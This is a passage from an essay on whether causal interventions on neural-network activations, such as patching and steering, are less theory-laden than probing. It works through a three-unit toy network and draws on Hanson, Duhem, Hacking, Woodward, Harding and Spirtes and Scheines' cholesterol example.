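# Causal interventions on activations and the theory-ladenness of probing

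## Probes, patches, steering and theory-laden evidence

In a causal intervention on activations, a researcher changes the internal numbers of a running neural network to learn what they do. In probing, the researcher leaves the network unchanged and trains a separate, much smaller program to recover some property of the input from the same numbers. Both methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Philosophers of science call evidence theory-laden when producing or interpreting it requires theoretical assumptions. Many researchers think that evidence from interventions is less theory-laden than evidence from probes.

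### Reading and changing activations

A neural network turns an input into an output in steps, each of which computes a new list of numbers from earlier ones. An activation h is the list computed at one place inside the network for one input. If h has d entries, it is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, specified by a vector v of length one. The dot product v·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) gives the position of h along v.

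Many interpretability researchers care about directions because they accept the linear representation hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that networks encode the features they use along directions, or in subspaces spanned by several directions, which need not line up with individual units. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite a wide range of earlier work that suggests it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

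To build a probe, a researcher first picks a property, say whether a sentence is in the past tense, and gathers inputs with the right label attached to each. The network processes them all, and the researcher stores the activations at one place. Training then looks for a list of weights w and a number b such that

w·h + b > 0

holds for the past-tense sentences and fails for the others. Accuracy well above chance on fresh sentences shows that the activations carry information about tense, in a form that a flat cut through the space can separate. The network's own output never enters into the exercise. A probe would score just as well if the network computed tense and then ignored it.

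Whole-state patching does involve the output. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation h′ at a chosen place. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces the activation h computed there with h′. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the chosen place matters for recalling where landmarks are. But the activation there may hold thousands of numbers, and the patch replaces all of them at once, so the result doesn't show which aspect of the activation changed the output.

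Subspace patching narrows this down. Along a single direction v, it replaces h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

Since v·v = 1, the dot product of this expression with v is v·h′. The new activation therefore has the same component along v as the other input's activation, and its components perpendicular to v are unchanged.

In steering, the researcher adds a fixed amount of a fixed vector:

h + αv.

A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, and the researcher sets the strength α by hand. Algebraically, a patch along v is a steering step with α set to v·h′ − v·h for each pair of inputs. In practice the two differ considerably, because a patch moves the activation along v only as far as the value from another real input, whereas a steering step can be as large as the researcher likes.

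### A three-unit network

Makelov and colleagues constructed a network small enough for a reader to check all of this by hand. It takes one number x, computes three hidden units, and combines them into one output:

h = x(1, 0, 1) = (x, 0, x)

output = (0, 2, 1)·h = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The network copies its input. For x = 3, h = (3, 0, 3), and for the other input, 5, h′ = (5, 0, 5).

A probe can decode whether x is positive without error from unit 1 alone or from unit 3 alone. Unit 2 is 0 for every input, so it carries no information about x. A probe on all three units computes w·h = (w₁ + w₃)x, so with b = 0 it is correct whenever w₁ + w₃ is above zero, whatever the weight on unit 2. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to choose among such solutions. Here the penalty yields equal weights on units 1 and 3 and none on unit 2. Units 1 and 3 have the same activations, so decoding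 can't show that x reaches the output only through unit 3.

Patching can distinguish them. Patching unit 1 changes the activation to (5, 0, 3), and the output is still 3. Patching unit 3 changes it to (3, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching unit 2 has no effect because it replaces a zero with a zero. Patching the whole state gives (5, 0, 5) and must output 5, because everything in the network passes through these three units.

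Adding a constant c to unit 1 alone doesn't change the output. Adding c to unit 3 alone raises the output by c, and adding it to unit 2 alone raises the output by 2c, because unit 2's output weight is 2.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Can a probe recover x from it? | yes | no | yes |
| Output after patching it from the run with x = 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
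| Output after adding 1 to it | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Someone who used only probes would treat units 1 and 3 as equals, while someone who used only steering would rank unit 2 first, because the same push moves the output twice as far at unit 2 as at unit 3. Yet unit 2 is the only unit that carries no information about x. The penalised probe's direction is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which is about 72 degrees from (0, 2, 1)/√5, the direction that moves the output furthest for a push of a given size.

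Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected, like unit 1, if changing its value never changes the output. They call a direction dormant, like unit 2, if swapping in values from ordinary inputs barely changes the output but some other value would change it a lot. Disconnected directions are common in real networks. In GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each MLP layer has an inner activation of 3,072 numbers, which the model compresses to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, three quarters of the space, therefore have no effect on later computation. A probe on that activation can still use all of these dimensions.

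In the table, only patching picks out unit 3, but this result depends on having tried the right directions. Makelov and colleagues designed the example to show that patching along a mixture of units 1 and 2 can have the same effect as patching unit 3. They also note that the three roles depend on the choice of axes, because after a suitable rotation of the hidden layer the mixed direction has the role of unit 3.

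On ordinary inputs, this network produces only activations of the form (t, 0, t). Steering unit 2 creates (3, 1, 3), which is off-distribution, meaning that the network does not reach it on ordinary inputs. The successful patch on unit 3 also creates an off-distribution state, (3, 0, 5). Of the patches that change the activation at all, only the whole-state patch produces an ordinary one. To conclude from the patch on unit 3 that the unit carries x in normal operation, one also has to assume that the network handles (3, 0, 5) in the same way as ordinary states. Anyone can confirm this here by inspecting the network's six weights, but in a language model it remains a theoretical assumption.

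### How evidence comes to depend on theory

The worry that experiments rest on theory is older than the term "theory-laden". The physiologist Claude Bernard had asked experimenters to set their theories aside and record the facts without preconceptions. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, answered that physicists cannot follow this rule. A physicist handles a concrete apparatus of glass and metal but reasons only about an idealised one that theory puts in its place. Without theory, the physicist could neither adjust an instrument nor interpret its reading.

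Duhem argued that an experiment only ever tests a group of hypotheses together, and that a failed prediction does not show which of them is at fault. For example, F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibration in polarised light runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener derived from this that certain bands of light and dark should appear, looked for them, and found none. But his derivation also relied on other assumptions from optics, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's proposal by giving up that assumption.

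The three-unit network example has the same structure. Suppose a researcher conjectures that the network stores x in unit 1 and predicts that a patch there will change the output from 3 to 5, but the output stays at 3. Unit 1 may not hold x, or it may hold x and the researcher may have been wrong to assume that the network uses whatever it stores. The patch alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but here the weights show that unit 1 holds x and nothing uses it.

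The word "theory-laden" comes from the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. In *Patterns of Discovery*, first published in 1958, Hanson (1965) imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe side by side on a hill at dawn. Their eyes receive the same light, but Tycho, who believes that the earth stands still, sees the sun begin its daily journey, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. Hanson thought that what the two men know already organises what they see, so they do not first take in a neutral picture and then interpret it. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) extended the point to scientific communities, whose shared frameworks shape which facts their members notice and what the words in their reports mean.

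Such claims combine several kinds of dependence on theory. The philosopher Harold Brown counted six in 1995, and *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, a 2011 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, goes through them, accepting some as obvious and rejecting others. To compare probes with interventions, it is enough to distinguish four places where theory can enter: deciding what to look for, trusting the instrument, describing the result, and assuming the theory under test.

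**Deciding what to look for.** Kuhn used the example of a swinging stone to show how a researcher's theory affects which data they collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, last substantively revised in January 2026) describes the example. A follower of Aristotle, who thinks of the stone as struggling to fall, would measure its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo, who thought of the swing as motion along a circle, measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

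Every method of studying activations requires such choices. To train a probe, researchers must choose a property and a set of labels, so they can't decode a feature that nobody has thought of. For whole-state patching, they choose a place in the network, a pair of inputs that differ in a relevant way, and an output to measure. Subspace patching adds the choice of a direction, and steering adds the choice of a strength. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024), a paper about machine learning as a scientific tool, discusses Wolfgang Pietsch's distinction between external and internal theory-ladenness. A method is externally theory-laden if researchers use theory to frame the problem and select the relevant quantities, and internally theory-laden if they also presuppose how those quantities depend on one another. By these definitions, a linear probe is theory-laden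 in both ways, because the researcher picks the property and, by using the formula w·h + b, assumes that a hyperplane can separate activations that have the property from those that don't.

**Trusting the instrument.** Hanson opens his chapter with two microbiologists looking at the same slide. One sees a Golgi body, a part of the cell. The other sees a clot produced by bad staining, with no counterpart in the living cell. Their disagreement is about the technique, so looking harder at the slide will not settle it.

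Researchers can check an instrument without first agreeing on the theory, though. In the 1920s, the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed over whether certain elements gave off charged particles under bombardment. Observers had to count faint flashes on a screen, and Pettersson's assistants saw flashes where Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this discredited the data, and nobody had to settle first which elements disintegrate.

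To trust a probe, we need to know whether the classifier detects something the network computed or computes the property itself from other information in the activation. To trust an intervention, we need to know whether the altered run is a fair guide to the unaltered one. Like the bad stain, adding 1 to unit 2 of the small network produces a striking effect that has no counterpart in normal operation.

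In a passage that Hanson quotes, Duhem describes a visitor to a laboratory who watches a spot of light move back and forth as an iron bar oscillates. The visitor asks the physicist what he is doing. The physicist replies that he is measuring the electrical resistance of some spools of wire, and that the visitor would have to take a course in electricity to understand why. Describing the result as a measurement of resistance, rather than as a moving spot, relies on a good deal of physics.

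Descriptions based on different theories can still have observations in common. Joseph Priestley, who believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, taught Antoine Lavoisier a test that measured how much the water level changed when a gas was added to a sample over water. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston. After Lavoisier abandoned phlogiston, he took the change as a measure of oxygen but continued to report the same water levels.

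In interpretability, the counterparts of the water levels are statements such as "the classifier was right on 97 per cent of new sentences" or "the output went from 3 to 5". People can agree on these even if they disagree about how to interpret them. "The network represents tense" and "unit 2 encodes x" are interpretations, which the numbers alone do little to establish. In the table above, patching unit 3 and pushing unit 2 both gave an output of 5, although only one of those units carries x.

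Peter Kosso's *Observation* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how a test can assume the theory it is testing. Theories guide the choice of observations, supply the language for reporting them, and support the reliability of the instruments. If one theory did all this for its own test, the test would be circular and passing it would be trivial. Kosso's solution is independence, meaning that although every observation may depend on some theory, it need not depend on the theory it is evidence for.

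Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, borrow the philosopher Allan Franklin's example of using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when they warm up. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when it warms up, so using it to measure a rise in temperature presupposes the answer. Calibrating it against a thermometer of another kind removes the circularity. Doboszewski and Elder count theory-ladenness as a problem if the assumptions rule out a conflicting result or make one very unlikely even if the theory is false, or if there is no independent check on the step that relies on them.

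An experiment can assume the theory it tests without meeting either condition. Robert Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge of the electron with oil drops, but his measurements could still have shown that it does not. Ritson and Staley (2020), in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism*, go further and reject the requirement of independence, which they attribute to Kosso and to the philosopher Ian Hacking. They studied measurements at the Large Hadron Collider that physicists calculate using an assumption about the proton's inner structure, then use to test assumptions of the same kind. The physicists repeat the calculation with every plausible alternative and widen the error bars by the amount the result changes. If the result depends heavily on the assumption, the error bars become too wide to distinguish the rival theories,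 and the result cannot support any of them.

The test for circularity is whether the result could have gone against the theory. A researcher can fail this test even in a network of three units by searching for a direction that changes the output, finding unit 2, and then citing the change as evidence that the network uses unit 2 to carry x. The search would have rejected any direction that left the output unchanged, so the result was certain. A researcher makes the same mistake with probing by trying a thousand properties, keeping the one that the probe decodes best, and citing its accuracy on the same data as a successful prediction.

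Theory at the other three places does not have this effect by itself. Galileo's interest in the time per swing did not fix how long a swing would take. A theory of electricity gave meaning to the moving spot of light without determining where the spot would stop. Mistakes at these places can do real damage, because a researcher may overlook the important quantity, trust a bad stain or mislabel a correct measurement. But the result can still surprise the researcher, and later work can reveal the mistake. In the 1870s, Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical, dismissing uneven ones as accidents. Photographs in 1894 showed him that splashes were normally uneven, and he then found uneven ones among his old drawings.

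Many philosophers now regard this kind of dependence as useful, not merely tolerable. A doctor can use a number in a notebook as evidence of a fever only if background knowledge identifies it as the reading of a working thermometer. Relying on that knowledge does no harm if it is correct, and without it the number would not bear on any theory. Termine and colleagues treat it as settled that experiments cannot be free of theory. In interpretability, a common complaint is that a probe or a patch presupposes something. Since every method does, the complaint has force only when it identifies the presupposition and shows how it could have produced the result.

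It also means that a general claim that interventions are "less theory-laden" than probes is too vague to assess. An intervention might need less theory than a probe in one respect and more in another, as the off-distribution states of the small network suggest. The precise question is where an intervention needs less theory than a probe: in deciding what to look for, in trusting the instrument, in describing the result, or in keeping the theory under test out of its own evidence.

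## Why intervening has been thought to need less theory than observing

Ian Hacking made the best-known case for intervention in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), a book about experiments and about whether the things scientists cannot see are real. His main example was the microscope. He complained that philosophers treated it as a tube to peer through, and argued in the eleventh chapter, *Microscopes*, that biologists learn to see with a microscope by interfering with the specimen.

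### Cells, grids and electrons

Hacking accepted that designing a new microscope requires some theory of light, but he denied that a biologist needs that theory to use one. Few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, and they learn by practice to ignore the fringes that an instrument adds to the image. Interfering with the specimen gives them more reason to trust what they see. When a biologist pushes a fine glass needle through a cell wall and watches fluid ooze into one part of the cell, it is hard to doubt that the part is really there.

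The history of the microscope also supports this view. Microscopists had long assumed that their instruments worked by refraction, like a magnifying glass. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe explained that a microscope recombines light that goes straight through the specimen with light that fine structures have diffracted, or bent aside. The theory of the instrument had changed completely, yet people had rightly believed much of what they saw through the older microscopes. Hacking had heard that physicists similarly first explained the field emission microscope's pictures of ring-shaped molecules as shadows and later as diffraction effects, but trusted the pictures throughout.

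These episodes suggest that the confidence did not come from the theory. They don't show that the confidence was justified, since people can also keep believing in a false image. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing about whether certain globules were part of living tissue. The globules were artefacts of the microscope.

Hacking's example of how to settle such a question comes from his first experience in a laboratory. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer, who was teaching Hacking, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. The method was to mount slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, photograph them in an electron microscope, and then photograph the same squares in a light microscope after fluorescent staining. The dots appeared in the same places, and Skaer concluded that he had been wrong.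 The two instruments rely on physical processes with almost nothing in common, so it would be, in Hacking's words, a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern. The comparison did not require knowing what the dots were, since "dense body" means only something that shows up under an electron beam without staining.

The grid also tests the microscopes. Its makers draw it large in pen and ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. They know what pattern a microscope should show because they made the grid to that pattern, and every kind of microscope shows it.

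In Hacking's most famous example, experimenters looking for fractions of the electron's charge changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Physicists have repeatedly revised their theories of the electron, but they can use electrons as tools without waiting for a final theory. Gross describes Hacking as a realist only about unobservable things durable enough to survive most changes of theory. A London Review of Books reviewer of *Representing and Intervening* quoted his slogan, "if you can spray them, then they are real", and wondered whether it was an argument or just a psychological remark about what convinces people. That objection has some force against the slogan, but less against Hacking's argument about the dense bodies, which is that two unrelated instruments would be unlikely to produce the same error.

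Scientists often have only one kind of instrument, or cannot reach the object to interfere with it, so Allan Franklin added to Hacking's strategies for telling a result from an artefact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes both sets. One of Franklin's additions is calibration. Before trusting a new spectrometer on an unknown substance, a physicist can check that it reproduces the Balmer series, a well-known set of lines in hydrogen's spectrum. Another is to look for an artefact that ought to be there. Chemists who had to mix a sample with oil expected the oil's spectrum to appear on top of the sample's, and trusted the spectrometer more when it did. From Hacking, Franklin took independent confirmation and the practice of making a change, predicting its effect and checking. If a stain should turn part of a cell blue and it does, the result supports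 both the microscope and the observation.

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that such checks can settle a serious dispute. Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good instrument to find out which results are correct. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. His main example was Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to find. Nobody had detected such waves before, so there was no known signal for testing Weber's apparatus in the standard way. Calibration needs a case where the answer is already known, as with Hacking's grid, and no such case exists for most of what goes on inside a language model. Researchers have to build one by making networks whose variables they know in advance.

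### What makes a change an intervention

A change that a scientist makes on purpose can still mislead. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), worked out which changes reveal causes. On his account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. (What "all other variables" covers depends on a prior choice of variables.)

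The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the idea with a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings on a storm. Someone who observes a low reading X should therefore expect a storm Y. Someone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set,

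P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

Pushing the needle by hand is not enough by itself. An experimenter might look at the air pressure first and set the needle to match, and the needle would then still predict storms. Or the act of intervening might affect the outcome by another route, as when patients recover because somebody gave them a pill and not because of the drug in it. To exclude such cases, Woodward requires four things of an intervention I on X, when the question is whether X causes Y:

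- I alone sets the value of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is also a cause of I.
- I does not change the other causes of Y, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

All these conditions use causal language, so Woodward cannot define causation in non-causal terms. But none of them includes a claim about whether X causes Y. An experimenter has to know something about how I works and what else it affects, but needs to know nothing about the link being tested. This is Kosso's independence in causal terms, because the test relies on causal assumptions that do not include the claim it tests.

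The patches on the three-unit network were tests of this sort. They distinguished between the equations "output = unit 1" and "output = unit 3", which fit every ordinary run equally well.

Overwriting a unit in a network meets Woodward's conditions about as well as anything can, because the program replaces one activation and leaves the rest of that layer unchanged. But if X is supposed to be a property such as the grammatical number of a subject, the activations that carry it may carry other properties too. Overwriting them would then also change other causes of the output, which the fourth condition forbids.

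### Ripples in a pond

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply Woodward's account to language models. They imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, which would show that the letters had left a recoverable trace on the water but would be no evidence that the pond represents the word. They argue that a successful probe may likewise recover a trace that plays no part in what the network does next. They ask whether probing yields evidence strong enough to refute a false hypothesis about how a network represents things, and conclude that researchers need to intervene. They compare intervening on networks to neuroscience, where researchers remove genes or switch on neurons with light, and note that no neuroscientist has as much control over a brain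 as a programmer has over a network.

One of the studies they describe, by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), used short texts about pouring coloured liquids in and out of beakers. The researchers ran two texts, each of which emptied a different beaker, through a language model. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the initial description of the second beaker with the corresponding ones from the second text. No actual text corresponds to the mixture, but it implies that both beakers are empty. The model's continuations fitted two empty beakers more often after the swap than with either original text, though not every time. When Li and colleagues tried the procedure on a similar network with random weights, it failed. This is Franklin's kind of check, because if the swap itself had put the right answer into the output, it should have done so in the random network as well.

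Millière and Buckner explain what such experiments add to probing by drawing on Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property Z of the input. The activations must carry information about Z (information). The system must use that information to perform its task (use). It must also be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent Z incorrectly (misrepresentation).

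A probe is enough to test for information. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that h carries about Z is the difference,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

A probe's expected error, measured by cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h). If the error is small, I(Z; h) must therefore be large, but the model may not use that information.

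To test whether a model uses information about Z, Harding would reduce that information in an activation, leave everything else about the activation unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about grammatical number moves both to 50 per cent, the model was using that information. If the probabilities instead move to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were", the intervention has affected something else, presumably tense, and the change in output doesn't support the hypothesis that the model uses number.

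The test for misrepresentation runs in the other direction. Harding imagines that Google's language model BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher shifts the activation towards "noun" without changing other properties. If the suspicion is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. A probe could show that the activation looks verb-like, but not that this caused the error.

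Harding includes the third condition so that representation can explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025), whose conditions are otherwise close to Harding's, drops it. The paper argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success on a particular task, so accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure. If this is right, interventions would no longer serve to test the third condition, but they would still test for use.

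### Five premises and three claims

Together these authors supply an argument with five premises:

1. Activations can carry information about a property even if nothing later in the network uses it.
2. A component is a cause of the output if some intervention on it, with the other variables held fixed, changes the output.
3. A researcher can make such an intervention without assuming that the component affects the output.
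4. After the intervention, the output depends on the network's own weights, which nobody trained to give the predicted result.
5. A researcher can alter a component and record the output without knowing what the component represents.

People who call interventions less theory-laden than probes may have any of three claims in mind, and each rests on different premises.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
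| Interventions rule out idle correlates | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Interventions can fail in ways the researcher did not arrange | 3 and 4 |
| Interventions need no theory of what is represented | 5 |

The claim about idle correlates has the best support. A probe didn't reveal that unit 1 of the small network was an idle correlate, but a patch did. However, a single patch with no effect doesn't always show that a unit is idle. Suppose a network stored x in two units and output the smaller of the two values. With x = 3, raising either unit alone to 5 would leave the output at 3, although both units matter. Woodward's definition correctly counts both as causes, because for each unit there is some intervention that would change the output with the other variables held at some value. With one unit held at 5, for example, raising the other from 3 to 5 would raise the output to 5. A researcher who tests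 one unit at a time will miss this effect.

Even after ruling out idle correlates, a researcher can also make the opposite mistake of treating a cause of the output as a representation when it carries no relevant information. By premise 2, unit 2 of the small network is a cause of the output, yet it carries no information about x. Harding therefore requires information as well as use. An intervention can test for use, but a researcher still needs a probe, or something equivalent, to test for information.

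Probes can fail, so the claim about unarranged failure can't be defended by denying this. A probe for x on unit 2 fails completely, which refutes the hypothesis that the unit carries x. But a probe score cannot count against a hypothesis about use. Researchers also train a probe to give the right answers, whereas nobody trained the language model in the beaker study to write sensible continuations from a mixture of two texts. That experiment could easily have produced nonsense.

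Even when Premise 4 holds, an experiment can be a poor test because of what the researchers do before or after the intervention. Physics has examples of both problems. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas, measuring a magnetic property of the electron, stopped looking for errors once their value reached 1, the figure their theory predicted. Many later measurements led physicists to agree on a different value. In another case, physicists designed a detector that recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. It could not have detected weak neutral currents, which produce no muon, and the physicists changed the design only after others had convinced them that such currents mattered. An interpretability researcher who tries one direction after another until the output changes repeats the first mistake. One who records only the probability of "is" against "are"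 risks the second, because they would miss a shift to "was".

The claim that interventions need no theory of what is represented is the most ambitious and the least secure. Premise 5 is true, since a researcher can patch a whole activation and record that the output changed, just as Skaer could photograph dense bodies without knowing what they were. But this shows only that something at that place matters. To conclude that the network represents grammatical number, the researcher has to supply the concept of grammatical number independently of the intervention.

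Under Harding's definitions, an intervention counts as reducing the information about Z only if it makes the predictions of probes for Z less certain. In principle this must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers read Z. Harding suggests linearity as one defeasible constraint on such probes. Probes for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before. A researcher therefore has to name Z, decide which other properties to control for and judge which probes are plausible. Harding calls all this an ideal that real experiments can only approximate. The experimenter also needs some theory of the task to say which change in the output to expect, so an intervention used for this purpose needs further theory on top of all that a probe needs.

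Hacking made a similar concession about cells. In 1947 *Life* magazine put an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense, because so little was then understood about genes. Hacking agreed that microscopy alone will never reveal all there is to know about the dense bodies, and thought that it would be blind without biochemistry. His argument was about whether a structure exists. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what a structure means, and he never said that intervening was enough to answer that question.

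### Tools that rest on theory

Philosophers of experiment have objected that instruments for manipulating things are as theory-laden as instruments for looking at them. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell relies on assumptions about needles, fluids and membranes. Even the use of agreement between microscopes as evidence depends on theory, because researchers need a theory of light and electrons to know that the microscopes work by different processes. If two instruments worked by the same process, their agreement would provide little evidence.

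Hacking's defenders can grant all of this and answer, with Kosso, that only independence matters. Hacking noted that the physics in a microscope is entirely independent of the cells or crystals studied with it. A mistake in optics might spoil the picture, but it will not favour one hypothesis about platelets over another. Franklin made a related point about agreement between two instruments. Because they have different backgrounds and errors, an artefact in one is unlikely to reappear in the other, and people who disagree about much of the physics can still accept this.

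The reply works for only part of an intervention on a network. The "needle" here is a line of code that overwrites some numbers, and a researcher can easily check that it has done so without any opinion about what the network represents. But the researcher also assumes that the altered run shows how the network behaves in normal operation. Millière and Buckner recognize this difficulty when they require that an intervention's effects not be explainable as mere disturbance. Whether an altered activation is a fair sample of normal operation depends on how the network works, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Interpretability has no theory of off-distribution states as independent as the optics that explained Hacking's instrument.

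### Can observation do as well?

A more radical objection is that manipulation has no special value as evidence. Hacking once denied that astronomy is a natural science, on the grounds that astronomers cannot create the phenomena they study. Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology* (2024), argue against this attitude and deny that experiments are superior in general. They call one method superior to another for a given system if it reliably discriminates between more of the hypotheses in question. Given good data and background knowledge, scientists can often find the same patterns in undisturbed nature that an intervention would have produced. Woodward's definition of an intervention allows this, since a process can satisfy his conditions without human involvement.

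Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment* (2025), defends a similar view with the case of John Snow, who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to contaminated water. Snow mapped the affected households and found that the pattern of infection followed the water supply. A household's water company had little to do with its class, so residents were in effect already divided into a treatment group and a control group. Mikhalevich argues that Snow would have reached the same conclusion if he had deliberately sent tainted water to a random sample of Londoners. She thinks that control over rival explanations is what matters, and that scientists can get it by intervening, by luck or by careful analysis.

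Observation sometimes works better than intervention. Drawing on work by Peter Spirtes and colleagues, Boyd and Matthiessen point out that an intervention on X cuts X off from its own causes. This destroys evidence about whether some hidden factor normally influences X, evidence that measurements of the undisturbed system might have preserved. Dian Fossey had a more practical reason to leave her gorillas alone, because interfering would have changed the behaviour she wanted to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory and observation uses such arguments to support treating observation and intervention within a single framework.

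By Boyd and Matthiessen's own standard, whether a probe or a patch is better depends on the question. A patch is better for finding out whether the output depends on unit 1 or unit 3, and a probe is better for finding out whether unit 2 normally carries x. Like the intervention that cuts X off from its causes, a patch shows the effects of an activation but not its usual causes.

A defender of interventions can still argue that networks are an unusually favourable case for them. Snow was lucky that water supply varied independently of social class. In the small network, units 1 and 3 vary together on every input, so there is no natural experiment to find. Language models offer more variety, and Harding mentions choosing inputs that separate two properties that usually occur together. But this helps only with properties that somebody has thought of. Boyd and Matthiessen allow that the case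 for randomised trials is strongest where scientists know least about the confounding factors, because randomising deals with factors that nobody has listed. Overwriting a unit has a comparable advantage, because it separates that unit from all the others in its layer, including those whose role nobody has guessed.

Patching gives more evidence than probing about what the network uses because it includes what the network computes after the activation, which a probe leaves out. This advantage does not depend on physically changing anything. Anyone who knows the weights of the small network can work out on paper what would happen if unit 1 were 5, and will get the same answer as someone who runs the patch. In a large model the calculation is too long to do by hand, and running the patch is a way of doing it.

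## Why a causal claim presupposes a choice of variables

A researcher who patches unit 1 or unit 3 of the small network has already decided that units are the things to patch. Woodward's definition of a cause presupposes a decision of this kind, because we can ask whether X causes Y only after choosing which quantities count as X and Y and which others to hold fixed. The resulting difficulty is not specific to neural networks, and philosophers analyzed it using examples from medicine and social science.

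### Two diets that lower cholesterol

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) imagine researchers who believe that high cholesterol causes heart disease and therefore recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it.

Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that a patient's risk of heart disease in per cent is

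R = 10 + 0.1·LDL − 0.2·HDL.

A patient with an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 60 has a total of 200 and a risk of 12 per cent. One diet lowers LDL by 20 and leaves HDL alone, so the total falls to 180 and the risk to 10 per cent. Another diet lowers HDL by 20 and leaves LDL alone. The total again falls to 180, but the risk rises to 16 per cent. A diet that takes a from LDL and 20 − a from HDL changes the risk by 4 − 0.3a percentage points, so the risk stays the same if two thirds of the cut comes from LDL.

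Two clinics could test these diets without error, assigning patients at random, making sure that everyone keeps to the diet, and confirming that the diets affect the heart only through cholesterol. Lowering total cholesterol by 20 has no single effect on risk, so one clinic would still report that it cuts the risk by two points and the other that it raises it by four.

Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation of total cholesterol ambiguous, because setting the total does not determine the levels of LDL and HDL, the underlying causes. In their hypothetical figures, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is then 80 per cent if LDL is high and 10 per cent if HDL is high. The rate in the whole population is 48 per cent, so setting everyone's total to medium could greatly raise or greatly lower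 it. Observing people whose total is already medium would not resolve the ambiguity, because that group includes both kinds of people and its rate of 61 per cent matches neither manipulation.

An honest account of the effect of a medium total would give the whole range of possible effects, weight them by their probability, or say that nobody can tell what the effect is. A randomised trial instead yields one figure, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would indicate how much that figure depended on the way the experimenters changed the total.

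A sum can be a suitable variable. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol and is 30 per cent at the medium level, whichever kind is high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still has no definite effect on another disease that HDL alone causes. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that one should judge an intervention relative to a particular effect, so problems with treating total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease are no reason to reject it as a cause of everything else.

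### One quantity with three effects

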